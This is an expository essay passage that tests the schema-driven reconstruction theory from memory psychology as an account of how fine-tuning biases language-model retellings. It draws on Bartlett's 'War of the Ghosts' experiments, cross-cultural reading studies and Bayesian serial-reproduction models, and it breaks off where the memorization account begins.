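# Schema-driven reconstruction as a model of how fine-tuning distorts model outputs

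## Fine-tuning, schemas and Bartlett's story experiment

In the psychology of memory, schema-driven reconstruction is the idea that people who retell something rebuild it from what they remember of the original and what they expect such things to be like. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained language model on a smaller, chosen set of texts or judgements. Applied to fine-tuning, the hypothesis is that the model changes unfamiliar material toward the expectations of its training community, the people who wrote those texts or made those judgements.

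Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on short stories by English writers, then asks it to retell a story from somewhere else. In the source, a family kills a goat to make peace with a dead grandfather, but in the retelling they lay flowers on his grave. The source doesn't mention flowers, though the English stories may well mention them. A detail that appears in the retelling but not in the source is called an intrusion.

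Something close to this happens in practice. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), an evaluation of AI-written stories for five African communities, found stories that carried the markers of one community where those of another belonged. In one story, umxhentso, a traditional dance, had become a food. This error is a reason not to take the hypothesis for granted, because a person with the wrong expectations would probably replace an unfamiliar dance with a familiar one, not with a food. The evaluation compared models and communities but did not compare one model before and after fine-tuning, so it does not establish where the errors came from.

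### How training gives a model its expectations

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, it adds one token to the text, then predicts again from the longer text. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) explains this process for engineers.

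Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model predicts each next token in an enormous collection of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers inside the network, to reduce the error. Regularities such as what a funeral or a war party is like end up in the weights without anyone specifying them, because they help with prediction.

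Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers collect pairs of a prompt $x$ and a target response $y$, and adjust the weights $\theta$ so that the model gives the target response a higher probability. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, state the objective as maximizing the log-likelihood of the response given the prompt. Because the model writes one token at a time, that quantity is a sum over the tokens of the response:

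$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. Suppose the model gives the three tokens of a target probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. Their natural logarithms add up to about −3.2, and the third token alone contributes −2.3. Training therefore pushes hardest where the model gave the target text a low probability. If the training community's characters keep laying flowers where the model gave a higher probability to something else, training will push hardest at those points.

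*WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, describes how developers usually compute the fine-tuning loss over the response tokens only, with the prompt serving as context. The objective therefore doesn't directly reward fidelity to the prompt. A model learns to stick to a source only to the extent that the target responses in its training data stick to theirs.

Preference optimization, the usual stage after that, replaces model answers with comparisons between answers. People (or another model) look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. In the older method, proximal policy optimization, developers first train a reward model, a separate model that predicts these judgements as a score $r(x,y)$. They then adjust the language model to maximize

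$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The second term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model. For each preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, it raises the difference

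$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Training should raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the reference model as the baseline. Under either method, judges compare whole answers, so any trait that the preferred answers tend to share can spread, including traits no judge had in mind.

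The training community can be small. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from human feedback, the developers used about 40 mostly English-speaking labelers and acknowledged that this group did not represent the people their models would affect. Fine-tuning also took less than 2 percent as much computation as pretraining. For the largest models in that project, Türkoğlu gives 4.9 units for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for preference optimization, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. A model may have associated graves with flowers before anyone fine-tuned it, so an English-looking intrusion alone is not evidence that fine-tuning introduced the association. Showing that it did requires comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning.

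A model writing a retelling draws on both knowledge in its weights and text in view, and much of the argument depends on distinguishing them. Knowledge in the weights is what the model retains from training. GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the questions in TriviaQA, a quiz benchmark, with no documents to consult and no worked examples, so those answers had to come from its weights. Text in view is text in the prompt, which the model can consult as it writes. In a small test that Türkoğlu recounts, a system that looked things up in a 2016 copy of Wikipedia correctly named 70% of the world leaders of 2016 and 4% of those of 2018. Replacing the copy changed the answers without retraining the part of the system that wrote them.

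A model can still make mistakes when copying a text in its prompt, because it predicts each token from both the prompt and its weights. When the source contains the word "goat", the prompt makes "goat" very likely at the right point, but not certain.

### What a schema is

A schema is organized general knowledge of how things of a kind usually go, which supplies expectations and fills gaps. Brewer and Nakamura (1984), in *The Nature and Functions of Schemas*, use the example of an office to show what a schema can and can't explain. Someone who has visited a strange office may later recall books or filing cabinets that were not there, because offices usually have them. The schema accounts for that error, but not for the visitor also recalling that the typewriter was an Underwood, since general knowledge of offices doesn't include the brand of a particular typewriter.

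For this reason Brewer and Nakamura separate two versions of the theory. In pure reconstruction, a new experience modifies the schema but leaves no record of its own, so all recall comes from general knowledge. They reject this version because it can't explain how someone remembers a specific detail like the Underwood. In partial reconstruction, recall combines the schema with specific details that survived. Almost all later schema theorists hold some form of the partial version, and it is the only one worth trying on a language model with a story in its prompt, because the prompt contains the specific details.

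Frederic Bartlett, the Cambridge psychologist who brought the term "schema" into the study of memory, defined it as "an active organization of past reactions, or of past experiences". Psychologists now often use the word to mean a structure in the head that stores information, which is the idea Bartlett was trying to get away from, according to Wagoner's *The Constructive Mind*. Bartlett compared using a schema to playing a tennis stroke. Past practice shapes how a good player meets each ball, but the player makes a new stroke every time instead of retrieving a stored copy.

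Hirst (2022), in *Breaking from the Past*, thinks neural networks make this idea precise. A new experience changes weights across the network and leaves no separate trace that one could identify as the memory. This likeness is the main reason to expect anything from the analogy with language models. But spreading knowledge over many weights does not rule out memorization, in which the weights store particular training texts so that the model can reproduce them closely.

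### "War of the Ghosts"

Bartlett ran his experiments between 1913 and 1916 and published them as a book, *Remembering*, in 1932. He set out to study conventionalization rather than memory. Conventionalization was his term for what happens to a story or design when it passes from one culture into another. Wagoner notes in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology* that remembering hardly comes up in Bartlett's early writing.

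That is why Bartlett chose a strange story. Two young men from a place called Egulac go to the river one night to hunt seals. Five men in a canoe come up and ask them to join a raid on a people upriver. Only one goes. During the fighting, he hears a warrior say that he has been shot, and he thinks the warriors are ghosts. He feels no pain. He goes home, lights a fire and tells everyone what happened. At sunrise he falls down, something black comes out of his mouth, and he dies.

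The anthropologist Franz Boas had recorded the tale from one of the last speakers of Kathlamet, a Native American language, translated it with the speaker's help and smoothed the English. Bartlett then cut some phrases, including one about blood, apparently to spare his British readers. The version his participants read was therefore already somewhat closer to English taste.

In the method of repeated reproduction, students, colleagues and other residents of Cambridge read the story twice at their normal speed and wrote it out from memory about 15 minutes later. The same people wrote it out again at longer and longer intervals, in one case after ten years. *War of the Ghosts*, a web page at DePaul University, reprints part of a version that one participant wrote after 20 hours.

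| Original | Retelling after 20 hours |
|---|---|
| One man refuses because he might be killed and his relatives don't know where he is | He refuses because of family ties |
| The warriors travel by canoe | They travel by boat |
| A young man says he has no arrows, just before the refusal | The man who has offered to go raises the lack of arrows |
| The young man hears that he has been hit and decides that his companions are ghosts | Someone is hurt, and a cry goes up that the enemy are ghosts |
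| He tells his story, goes quiet and falls at sunrise | He is still telling it, at dawn, when he falls |
| Something black comes out of his mouth | Something black comes out of his mouth |

The participant kept the outline of the story but lost its point, that the hero had been travelling with ghosts. The participant also turned a vague fear into a respectable motive, yet kept the oddest detail unchanged.

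Many participants made most of these changes. They left out more details as time went on. Seal hunting became fishing, and by the second attempt more than half of the participants had changed canoes to boats. They got place names wrong and later omitted them. The story moves from event to event with little explanation, so people also added links. Bartlett compared them to viewers of a silent film who supply the missing captions without noticing. One man could not see how somebody could be wounded and feel nothing, until he decided that "Ghosts" must be the name of a clan. Each person's first version contained the biggest changes and set the pattern for their later ones.

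Hirst points out that the omissions did not interest Bartlett. If memory were a storehouse, it might lose things but shouldn't produce things that nobody put in, such as the island on which many participants set the tale, or the foam at the mouth that replaced the story's "something black". Likewise, when a language model retells a story, leaving out the goat could mean many things, but adding flowers gives an investigator something to trace.

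In the method of serial reproduction, each person read the version that the previous person had written and wrote it out from memory after 15 to 30 minutes. The drift was larger here. In one chain, the "something black" becomes a black thing that rushes from the man's mouth, and later a great black thing that flies out. Then his soul flees "black from his mouth". In later versions the soul is no longer black, and then it becomes his spirit, which leaves this world, a stock English phrase for dying. In the last version a companion tells him that he won't die, but he does, and no spirit is mentioned. No single change is very large, but Wagoner reads the series as movement toward a stable, conventional form.

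Two other results from the chains are relevant to language models. Bartlett compared a chain of English participants with a chain of Indian participants and found that each group changed the story in its own characteristic way, with the Indian group elaborating more. A test of the hypothesis on language models would have to vary the community while holding the story fixed, and this comparison is the nearest he came to doing that. He also found that the direction of change depended on the kind of text, since stories gained explanatory links as people passed them on and arguments lost theirs.

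Bartlett's procedure was informal. He reported few counts and mostly printed whole retellings for readers to judge. Wagoner defends this choice because readers can check an interpretation against a full text but not against an average. According to Hirst, Bartlett would stop students as they crossed the quad, days or years later, and ask what they remembered. He also found changes in retellings of more familiar passages, including a report of a croquet match, so his results do not show how much unfamiliarity increases distortion. The basic pattern has held up. In *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, Bergman and Roediger followed his procedure closely and again found forgetting and rationalization. *Bartlett revisited* (2014) confirmed that passing a story from person to person distorts it more than one person's repeated retellings do.

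### What Bartlett did not say

Textbooks usually present Bartlett as concluding that memory is unreliable because it is reconstructive. Bartlett is partly to blame for this, since he wrote in one of his summaries that remembering is "hardly ever really exact". But Ost and Costall argue in *Misremembering Bartlett* that his experiments never supported so sweeping a claim and that his theory does not imply it. In his theory, people change material that clashes with their schemas if they can still absorb it, while material that fits should come through more or less intact.

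Bartlett's book includes many examples of accurate recall. A Swazi herdsman could give exact details of past cattle deals because his interests had given him detailed knowledge that each new deal fitted into. One woman still remembered two of the proper names from "War of the Ghosts" ten years later. Late in life Bartlett wrote that he had never said literal recall was impossible, only that it needed special conditions. Wagoner makes the same correction in *The Constructive Mind*, where he argues that Bartlett used "constructive" as a term of praise and thought construction could lead to accuracy.

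On a schema account, fine-tuning a language model on a community's stories should make it better at handling that community's material but more likely to distort material from elsewhere. An account that predicted distortion everywhere would misread Bartlett and be easy to refute.

Even with the correction, the theory doesn't predict what will happen to strange details. In Bartlett's retellings, they sometimes vanished, sometimes turned into something familiar, and sometimes survived for years. Brewer and Nakamura rightly complain that a schema theory explains little unless it can predict which of these will happen. Anyone who applies the theory to language models faces the same problem, and has to commit to a prediction before looking at the outputs.

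### Three tasks and three accounts

Bartlett's participants wrote the story from memory, whereas language models often have the text in their context when they retell it. Experiments on "retelling" by models cover at least three different tasks.

One task is to recall a text from the model's training data when the prompt contains only a request for it. This is closest to repeated reproduction. However, a person's second attempt builds on the first, while answering a request doesn't change a model's weights, so a model asked again in a new conversation starts from the same place.

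Another task is transforming a text contained in the prompt, as in summarizing, editing or retelling a story. Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026), in *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, had three families of models rewrite 2,000 news articles as summaries and as stories. They set aside a third of the distortions they detected because the perspective they had assigned to the model justified them, so some apparent distortion is the model following instructions. Forgetting can't explain an intrusion when the source is in the prompt, so an intrusion here is more surprising than one in Bartlett's data. Post-training can also make intrusions rarer. When working from a supplied text, InstructGPT added unsupported information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The hypothesis about training communities concerns the direction of the remaining intrusions.

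In the last task, models retell a text in a chain, each working from the previous model's version. This resembles serial reproduction, except that each model can normally read its source while writing, which Bartlett's participants could not do. Biases too small to notice in one retelling can add up along the chain.

Researchers have since tested a language model on "War of the Ghosts" itself and, in later experiments on people, expressed Bartlett's loose idea of expectation as a Bayesian calculation. Neither resolves the basic difficulty that several different mechanisms could produce the same detail, such as the flowers on the grandfather's grave.

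According to the schema account, fine-tuning teaches a model general expectations about life in the community that wrote the training texts, where families honour their dead with flowers, and the model uses these expectations to fill gaps in an unfamiliar story and alter it. According to the memorization account, the flowers come from particular stories in the training data, which the weights store closely enough to reproduce. According to the trained-style account, post-training rewards a certain manner of writing, perhaps milder and tidier, which the model applies to all stories. The model would then replace the killing of the goat with something gentler, whoever wrote the fine-tuning texts.

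## The schema account: outputs as a compromise between input and expectation

According to the schema account, the flowers on the grandfather's grave in the model's output are a compromise between the source text, in which the family kills a goat, and what the model has learned to expect of families who honour their dead. Psychologists have tested the same idea on people for decades. In the most useful experiments, two groups read the same texts, so any difference between the groups must come from the readers.

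### The same texts, two sets of readers

Bartlett gave "War of the Ghosts" mainly to people in Cambridge, so a sceptic could reply that the story is hard for anybody. Steffensen, Jogdeo and Anderson addressed this objection with a balanced design in *A cross-cultural perspective on reading comprehension* (1978, published as a journal article in 1979). They prepared two letters of similar structure, one about an American wedding and one about an Indian wedding, and gave both to adults from both countries.

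*Register, Cohesion, and Cross-Cultural Reading Comprehension* (Steffensen, 1981) describes the procedure. After reading each letter, readers did an unrelated task, so that they couldn't rely on short-term memory, and then wrote the letter out. The experimenters told them to reproduce it exactly, keep the events in order and paraphrase closely where they had forgotten the wording, so that no one would treat the task as creative writing.

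Each group read the letter about a wedding in its own culture faster, recalled more of it correctly, and added more details that suited the culture. With the other letter, readers made more errors that seriously changed the meaning, sometimes replacing a foreign custom with a similar-looking one from their own culture. Because the Indian readers did better with the Indian letter, the difficulty of the text alone can't explain the other group's trouble with it.

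For example, the writer of the American letter marvels at how well the men look, given that Thursday's stag party kept them out until three in the morning. Eight of the Indian readers recalled the stag party but left out the remark about the men's appearance, which the party was meant to explain. Someone who doesn't know what happens at stag parties has no reason to connect the two.

Reynolds, Taylor and colleagues (1981), in *Cultural Schemata and Reading Comprehension*, say the wedding study appears to provide "the firmest empirical support" for the view that culture shapes what people take from a text. Two of them had run that study, so their judgment is not neutral, but its balanced design does rule out the obvious alternative explanation.

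Steffensen later uncovered the Indian letter one clause at a time for two women, an Indian and an American, and asked them what they understood so far. The letter's writer remarks that the groom's parents made no trouble over the wedding even though he is their only son. The Indian woman understood the remark at once, since the parents of an only son can make demands. The American woman decided that the groom must be marrying beneath him and suggested that the bride was a chambermaid. She hadn't forgotten anything, because the earlier clauses were still on the page. Two readers are little more than an illustration, but a language model with a source in its prompt is more like her than like someone writing from memory.

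Steffensen and Colker (1982), in *The Effect of Cultural Knowledge on Memory and Language*, repeated the balanced design with spoken stories and reported fuller numbers. Their listeners were 15 Aboriginal women from a settlement in Australia's Northern Territory and 15 white American women from Illinois. Each woman heard two 346-word stories. After each story, she answered questions about herself and then retold the story aloud as closely as she could. In the Western story, a boy falls ill, probably from a bad egg sandwich, and his mother takes him to a doctor. In the Aboriginal story, a sacred animal puts bones into a man's body. A healer brushes them out with a branch, and about twenty men cut their arms to give him blood, which he drinks.

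The Americans recalled 27% of the idea units (roughly, single statements) in the Western story and 15% of those in the Aboriginal one. On average, they added culturally fitting material to 3.4 units of the Western story and 0.2 of the Aboriginal one, and they distorted 6.5 units of the Aboriginal one. Six of them remembered the mother calling the doctor first to make an appointment, which is normal in Illinois but absent from the story. The blood the man drank became a transfusion. In another retelling he caught a disease from an animal and "had trouble with his bones".

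The Aboriginal women also made errors. One thought the boy's problem was starvation, which fits health workers' warnings about malnutrition in Aboriginal communities better than it fits the story. When the women retold the Aboriginal story, they added things they already knew, such as that the place where the man camped was dangerous to step on.

The results from this second group also suggest something like a dose effect. The Aboriginal women had some experience of Western medicine, whereas the Americans had none of Aboriginal medicine. When retelling the foreign story, the Aboriginal women added an average of 17.1 words of fitting elaboration and the Americans 6.9. One weakness of the study is that the two researchers scored every retelling themselves. Another is that some Aboriginal women were too embarrassed by the traditional story to say much about it, though this is less worrying because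 it would have worked against the predicted result.

Readers from communities less far apart than these can also interpret the same text differently. Reynolds and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which students of physical education and students of music education read a passage that could describe either a wrestling match or a prison break. The physical education students usually read it as a wrestling match, and the music education students usually read it as a prison break. Most of the students reported that no other reading had occurred to them. The physical education students were all male and the music education students all female, so their courses may not fully explain the difference.

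Reynolds and colleagues gave 186 eighth-graders in Illinois a boy's letter about an incident in a lunch line. The letter describes "sounding", a contest of ritual insults found mainly among Black teenagers. Black pupils more often interpreted the incident as verbal play, and white pupils as a fight. The boy writes that "the dozens were flying", meaning the insults. Steffensen quotes a rural white pupil who recalled that "the fists were flying by the dozens", which kept the word "dozens" but used it to mean a large number. The overall effect was modest, since every group rated statements about a fight as more likely to have been in the letter than statements about sounding.

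In these studies, an elaboration is an addition that suits the culture of the story, and a distortion is a change that doesn't. Under the schema account, both have the same cause. If a model fine-tuned on English stories adds flowers to an English funeral, most readers will not notice, although the model has done the same thing it did to the goat. An investigator who counts only the changes that look wrong will therefore miss the elaborations, which are evidence of the same process.

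### Delay and familiarity

In *Intrusion of a Thematic Idea in Retention of Prose* (1974), Sulin and Dooling varied readers' expectations by changing only a name. Some people read a short biographical passage about a famous person, such as Hitler, and others read the same passage about a person with an invented name. Later they had to pick out the sentences they had read. People who had seen the famous name were more likely to "recognize" sentences that were true of that person but not in the passage. They made more of these errors after a week than after a few minutes.

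In a later variant, learners saw 16 sentences about Hitler or an invented character. Half of the sentences were historically wrong for Hitler. Learners copied or paraphrased each sentence, then tried to recall it immediately or after 48 hours. How often they normalized sentences and added new material depended strongly on whom the sentences were about and how long they had waited. Whether they had copied or paraphrased the sentences affected how much they recalled.

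Beliefs show a similar pattern. Reynolds and colleagues describe an experiment in which Read and Rosson had firm supporters and opponents of nuclear power read about a fire at a nuclear power station. Their beliefs had little influence on a test taken straight afterwards. After a week or two, when shown statements that were not in the passage, supporters tended to accept the pro-nuclear ones and reject the anti-nuclear ones, while opponents did the reverse. Bergman and Roediger (1999) replicated Bartlett's work, testing people after 15 minutes, a week and six months, and found that distortions made up a growing share of what people recalled.

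All this fits the account, because expectation should have more influence as the record of the original fades. But it also makes the account harder to apply to a model that has the original text in its context, where the record doesn't fade.

*Effects of the Reader's Schema At Different Points in Time* reports an experiment in which people adopted a particular point of view before reading a story, shortly after reading it or long after. In each case the point of view affected what they recalled. A viewpoint adopted long after reading can't have changed how people read the story, so expectation must also act during recall. However, the experiment concerned which parts of the story people recalled, and it does not show that a late change of viewpoint makes them add things.

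The account also implies that familiar material should survive retelling better. To test this, experimenters had 80 psychology students pass two stories down chains of five people. The stories were "War of the Ghosts" and the Vanishing Hitchhiker, an urban legend in which a doctor gives a lift to a young woman who disappears from his car and turns out to have died almost two years earlier. In a pilot study, people had rated the legend as much more familiar in setting, structure and language.

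Averaged over the chains, students kept 24.3% of the details of the legend and 21.2% of those of "War of the Ghosts", with no reliable difference in broad themes. The difference in details is as predicted, but small. The two stories also lost details at about the same rate from one person to the next, though one might expect the strange story to lose them faster. This experiment therefore supports the claim about familiarity. Counting the surviving details does not show how the others changed, so the evidence for the claim about the direction of change has to come from the studies with two communities.

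### Two objections from memory research

In *Some Experiments Relating to Bartlett's Theory of Remembering* (1967), Gauld and Stephenson suspected that Bartlett's participants hadn't tried very hard to be accurate. They found that people given strict instructions to be accurate made fewer errors, and that people could later identify many of their own inventions. Perhaps Bartlett's participants knew they were inventing details to fill gaps in their memory of the story, and did so to be helpful.

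The wedding study is a fair reply to this objection, because its readers had strict instructions and their errors still followed their culture. In the chains that used the hitchhiker legend and "War of the Ghosts", half of the students wrote as if for a police officer and half as if for a friend. Writing for the police officer raised the overall share of details retained from 20.1% to 25.5%, so Gauld and Stephenson were right that instructions matter. But the strict audience helped only with the legend, presumably because being careful can't recover details a person never took in.

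A deliberate guess also draws on the guesser's expectations. Someone who has forgotten why a young man refused to join a raid, and guesses, will choose a reason that seems sensible in their own culture. The objection therefore weakens a theory of memory more than a theory of outputs, and for language models the outputs are what matter. But it does affect how to test a model. If an intrusion disappears once the prompt forbids additions, the model probably made it because the instructions allowed it, so a test should include a version of the instructions that forbids additions.

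Alba and Hasher criticized schema theories more broadly in *Is Memory Schematic?* (1983), a review of the experiments to date. They argued that people remember far more detail than these theories allow, including detail that a schema should have filtered out. Their argument is decisive against pure reconstruction but much weaker against the partial reconstruction that Brewer and Nakamura accept, which allows some details to survive.

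However, if this reply allows any mixture of detail and expectation, the theory fits both accurate and wildly inaccurate recall, so it needs a rule for how much detail and expectation each contribute.

The schema account also has to explain why violating an expectation sometimes makes an event more memorable. Bower, Black and Turner (1979) studied scripts, which are schemas for routine sequences of events. When a text presented some of the actions out of order, people tended to recall them in the usual order, as the schema account predicts. But they remembered departures from the script that mattered to someone's goal better than they remembered the routine actions.

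### The compromise as arithmetic

Bayesian models of memory add a rule for how much input and expectation each contribute. They treat remembering as estimation, in which a person combines an imperfect record of something with general knowledge of what such things are like, weighting each by its reliability.

We can score how openly a family grieves at a funeral on a scale with an arbitrary zero, where very restrained funerals are near 0 and loud, public ones are near 20. The funeral in the source is at $x = 10$. The reader's prior, or what the reader expects before taking the story into account, has mean $m$ and variance $V$. A small $V$ means the reader expects funerals to be much alike. Between reading and writing, the record of $x$ picks up random error, or noise, with variance $N$.

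If both the prior and the noise follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the best estimate weights each source of information by one over its variance. Averaged over the noise, the expected output is

$$\frac{x/N + m/V}{1/N + 1/V} = w\,x + (1-w)\,m, \qquad w = \frac{V}{V+N}$$

The weight $w$ is the share of the answer that comes from the input. With $V = 4$, the same funeral gives the following results.

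| Prior mean $m$ | Noise $N$ | Weight $w$ | Expected output for $x = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 0 | 12 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 12 | 0.25 | 17.5 |

A reader from a restrained community with a good record of the funeral (the top row) remembers it as slightly more restrained than it was. With a poor record, the same reader remembers something close to a funeral in their own community. A reader from the demonstrative community with an equally poor record errs by the same amount in the opposite direction. This example is a simplified version of the wedding study. A fixed value of $w$ also answers Alba and Hasher's objection, because it allows people to keep most of the detail and still show a bias.

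The output depends on the variance $V$ as well as the mean. With $m = 0$ and $N = 1$, reducing $V$ from 4 to 1 moves the output from 8 to 5, even though the typical funeral hasn't changed. A model fine-tuned on a small and uniform set of stories could therefore distort more than one fine-tuned on a varied set with the same average.

*How and Why Does Schematic Knowledge Affect Memory?* (2022), a review of such models and the evidence for them, gives the standard explanation for why people remember this way, which is that biasing memories toward prior knowledge makes them more accurate on average. Suppose the funerals a reader meets actually vary around $m$ with variance $V = 4$, and that $N = 12$. Relying on the record alone gives an average squared error of 12. The compromise reduces it to $VN/(V+N) = 3$.

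Relying on the prior reduces error only when the prior describes the material. For the foreign funeral at 10, the reader who expects 0 has an average squared error of 57, compared with 12 for trusting the record alone. Combining the record with expectation cut the error to a quarter for familiar material, but here it makes the error almost five times larger. This contrast is also the best statement of what Bartlett's defenders mean when they insist that construction can produce accuracy.

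Serial reproduction follows from applying the formula repeatedly. Subtracting $m$ from both sides shows that one retelling multiplies the distance between the story and the prior mean by $w$. If everyone in the chain shares the same prior and noise, the expected version after $k$ retellings is

$$m + w^k (x - m)$$

With $m = 0$ and $w = 0.25$, the funeral's value falls from 10 to below 1 by the second retelling. With $w = 0.8$, it falls more slowly, to 8, 6.4, and then about 5.1, but it is near 1 after ten retellings, so a bias that nobody would notice in one version can erase the original over a long enough chain.

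Xu and Griffiths proved a more general result in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Memory Biases on Serial Reproduction* (2010). They modelled a chain of people who share a prior, meaning the distribution they expect before seeing anything. Each person infers what the original was probably like and produces a version from that inference. In the long run, the versions follow the prior regardless of the starting item. They therefore keep varying around $m$ as much as people expect such things to vary.

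They then tested the theory in four experiments with very simple materials, such as drawings of fish that differed in width. When they first taught people which widths to expect, the reproductions in the chains moved toward those widths. This result is cleaner than any of Bartlett's because the experimenters supplied the prior themselves, which is roughly what a developer does when fine-tuning a model. However, reproducing a fish's width is very different from retelling a folk tale, and the proof doesn't show how many retellings a story would need to converge on people's expectations.

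The model still can't account for the finding by Bower and colleagues about departures from a script. Its bell-shaped prior moves the strangest details furthest, yet people sometimes remember an oddity best, and Bartlett's readers held on to the "something black". A prior that allows for extraordinary stories can explain this, because it pulls mild peculiarities toward the expected value but leaves glaring ones almost unchanged. Suppose the reader thinks there is one chance in ten that a story concerns something extraordinary, in which case the variance is 100 instead of 4. With $m = 0$ and $N = 1$, a record of 10 now produces an output of about 9.9 instead of 8, because the reader concludes from so extreme a value that the story is one of the extraordinary ones. A record of 2 still produces about 1.6.

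This version seems right for "War of the Ghosts", in which canoes became boats while the black thing stayed. But it adds two more numbers that an investigator could adjust after seeing the results, so anyone who uses it has to set them beforehand.

### Translating the symbols

For a fine-tuned model, most of the symbols have a natural counterpart, and several of those are measurable.

| Symbol | In a person | In a fine-tuned model |
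|---|---|---|
| $x$ | The detail in the story | The detail in the source |
| $m$ | What the person's culture has taught them to expect | The model's average output when nothing in the prompt settles the matter |
| $V$ | How much variation the person expects | How much those outputs vary |
| $N$ | Error between reading and writing | Error in using the source, whether it is in the weights or in the prompt |
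| $w$ | How far recall follows the original | How far the output moves when an investigator changes the source |

To estimate $m$ and $V$, an investigator could have the model write, without a source, a few hundred stories about a family making peace with a dead grandfather, and look at what the family does. Doing this before and after fine-tuning would show how far fine-tuning had moved the prior. To estimate $w$, the investigator could change the rite in the source and see how much the retelling changes. Only $N$ has to be inferred from $V$ and $w$, as $V(1-w)/w$.

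Most details in a story are words rather than points on a scale, so odds are often more convenient than averages. The odds of "flowers" against "goat" in the retelling equal the odds without any source, multiplied by a factor for how strongly the source favours one or the other. In an invented example, a model with no source is 50 times as likely to write about flowers as about a goat, and seeing the goat in the source shifts the odds towards the goat by a factor of 5,000. The odds of flowers against goat are then 1 to 100, so flowers replace the goat in about 1% of retellings. If fine-tuning raises the starting odds from 50 to 500 and the source has the same effect, flowers replace the goat in about 9%.

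If the source doesn't mention what the family brought to the grave, the source's factor is close to 1 and the starting odds determine the result. Flowers then appear in about 98% of the retellings that name one of the two, even before fine-tuning. So expectation should fill gaps in a story long before it overwrites explicit details. The American women who added a phone call to the doctor were filling such a gap.

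Any model's odds can be split this way, so the split itself has no empirical content. The substantive claim is that fine-tuning changes the starting odds but leaves the source's influence roughly unchanged. This could easily be false, because developers also use post-training to make models stick to documents. A model that gained both stronger expectations and greater fidelity might distort less than before, so an investigator would have to measure both.

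### What is the noise when the text is in view?

When a model recalls a text from training, noise is easy to explain because the weights hold only an imperfect trace of the text, later training can disturb that trace, and the model has to fill in the rest. When the source is in the prompt, the model has an intact copy while it writes. If $N$ is zero, then $w$ is 1 and the formula predicts no distortion.

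Several things could take the place of forgetting in a network. One is that the network may give the wrong passage too much weight, particularly in a long document. It turns the source's tokens into lists of numbers and, at each step of writing, combines the ones it weights as relevant. Misplaced weight would be error in much the sense the formula requires.

The source may also be ambiguous even to a reader who has every word of it. The American woman reading the Indian letter at one point took "they" to mean the bride and groom when the writer meant the bride's parents, and she corrected herself only after reading the whole sentence. A model that interprets ambiguous phrases according to its training community's habits would make the same sort of mistake, even with the full text in its context.

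Loose instructions are a different case, because a request to retell a story in one's own words permits changes, and a model that makes them hasn't misread anything. Gauld and Stephenson's objection applies fully here. Random sampling is another separate case. A model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so an unlikely word will sometimes appear, but the sampling doesn't determine which unlikely words are more probable.

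Using one symbol for all of this is the step that is only an analogy. In people, experimenters can increase the noise by waiting a week, and the delay studies show that people then rely more on expectation. Waiting does not change a prompt. The nearest equivalent would be to delete or garble a growing share of the source's words and see whether the retelling moves toward what the model writes with no source at all. A move toward $m$ would show that the model combines evidence and expectation in something like the way the formula describes, but not that it does so when the source is intact.

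### What the account predicts

| Prediction | Evidence from people | What would count against it in a model |
|---|---|---|
| The training community sets the direction of the changes | The wedding letters and the two illness stories | Models fine-tuned on different communities change a story in the same way |
| Unfamiliar inputs change more | The wedding letters and, weakly, the urban legend | A community's own stories change just as much |
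| Default values fill gaps | The phone call in Steffensen and Colker | Additions are no more typical of the training community than of other people |
| Details that don't fit drop out | The lost point of the stag party | Details survive equally often whether or not they fit |
| Repetition leads to convergence | Xu and Griffiths's chains | Chains that start from different stories stay apart |

Investigators should rely on the prediction about direction, because few processes would make two differently fine-tuned copies of the same model err in opposite directions on the same story. Many processes, including plain difficulty, could make a model change unfamiliar stories more than familiar ones. Investigators should also judge familiarity relative to the community, by giving the same story to models with different fine-tuning. Comparing a strange story with an ordinary one on a single model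 would bring back the problem that the wedding study solved.

Whether unfamiliar inputs change more depends on how change is measured. In the formula, a detail twice as far from $m$ moves twice as far, but it covers the same fraction of the distance. Unfamiliar inputs should therefore show larger changes in absolute size, but the fraction may be the same as for familiar inputs unless the unfamiliar ones are also noisier, as they probably are for a reader who can't follow them.

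The claim that details that don't fit the schema drop out is the weakest of the five, because of the same finding about scripts. A defensible version would be that mildly odd details disappear or become normal, while very odd ones that drive the plot survive. Testing this would require people to rate the details for oddness and importance before any model retells the story.

The schema account might extend to style as well as content. Brewer and Hay (1983), in *Reconstructive Recall of Linguistic Style*, hypothesized that people make reconstructive errors in which they recall unusual stylistic forms as standard ones. If schemas also cover style, then the schema account and the trained-style account both predict retellings in smoother prose than the original, so such a retelling isn't evidence for one account over the other.

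These claims have mostly been defended for people. Steffensen and colleagues argue that culture directs the errors, Xu and Griffiths argue for convergence, and *How and Why Does Schematic Knowledge Affect Memory?* argues that the bias improves accuracy on average, but none of them addresses fine-tuned models. Most research connecting schemas with language models uses a trained network to represent a person's general knowledge and explain human memory. Such research can show that a network is a good model of how people forget a story without showing how the network changes a document in its prompt.

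## The memorization account: outputs as stored training text

On the memorization account, a model retelling an unfamiliar story adds pieces of whichever texts stored in its weights are most like the story. The flowers on the grandfather's grave are one of those pieces, and the model doesn't need any general idea of what families do for their dead to add them.

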